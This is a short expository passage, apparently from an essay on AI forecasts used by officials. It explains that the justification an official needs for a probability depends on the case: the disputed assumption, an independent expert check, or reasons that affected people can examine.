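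Officials who ask for a probability to be justified can need different things, and a longer rationale may provide none of them. An official with conflicting forecasts needs to know which assumption the forecasters disagree about. An official who doubts the AI needs an independent source, such as a virologist who can confirm that the AI's 40% for a new drug is plausible. An official who must defend the decision to the people it burdens needs reasons that those people can also examine.
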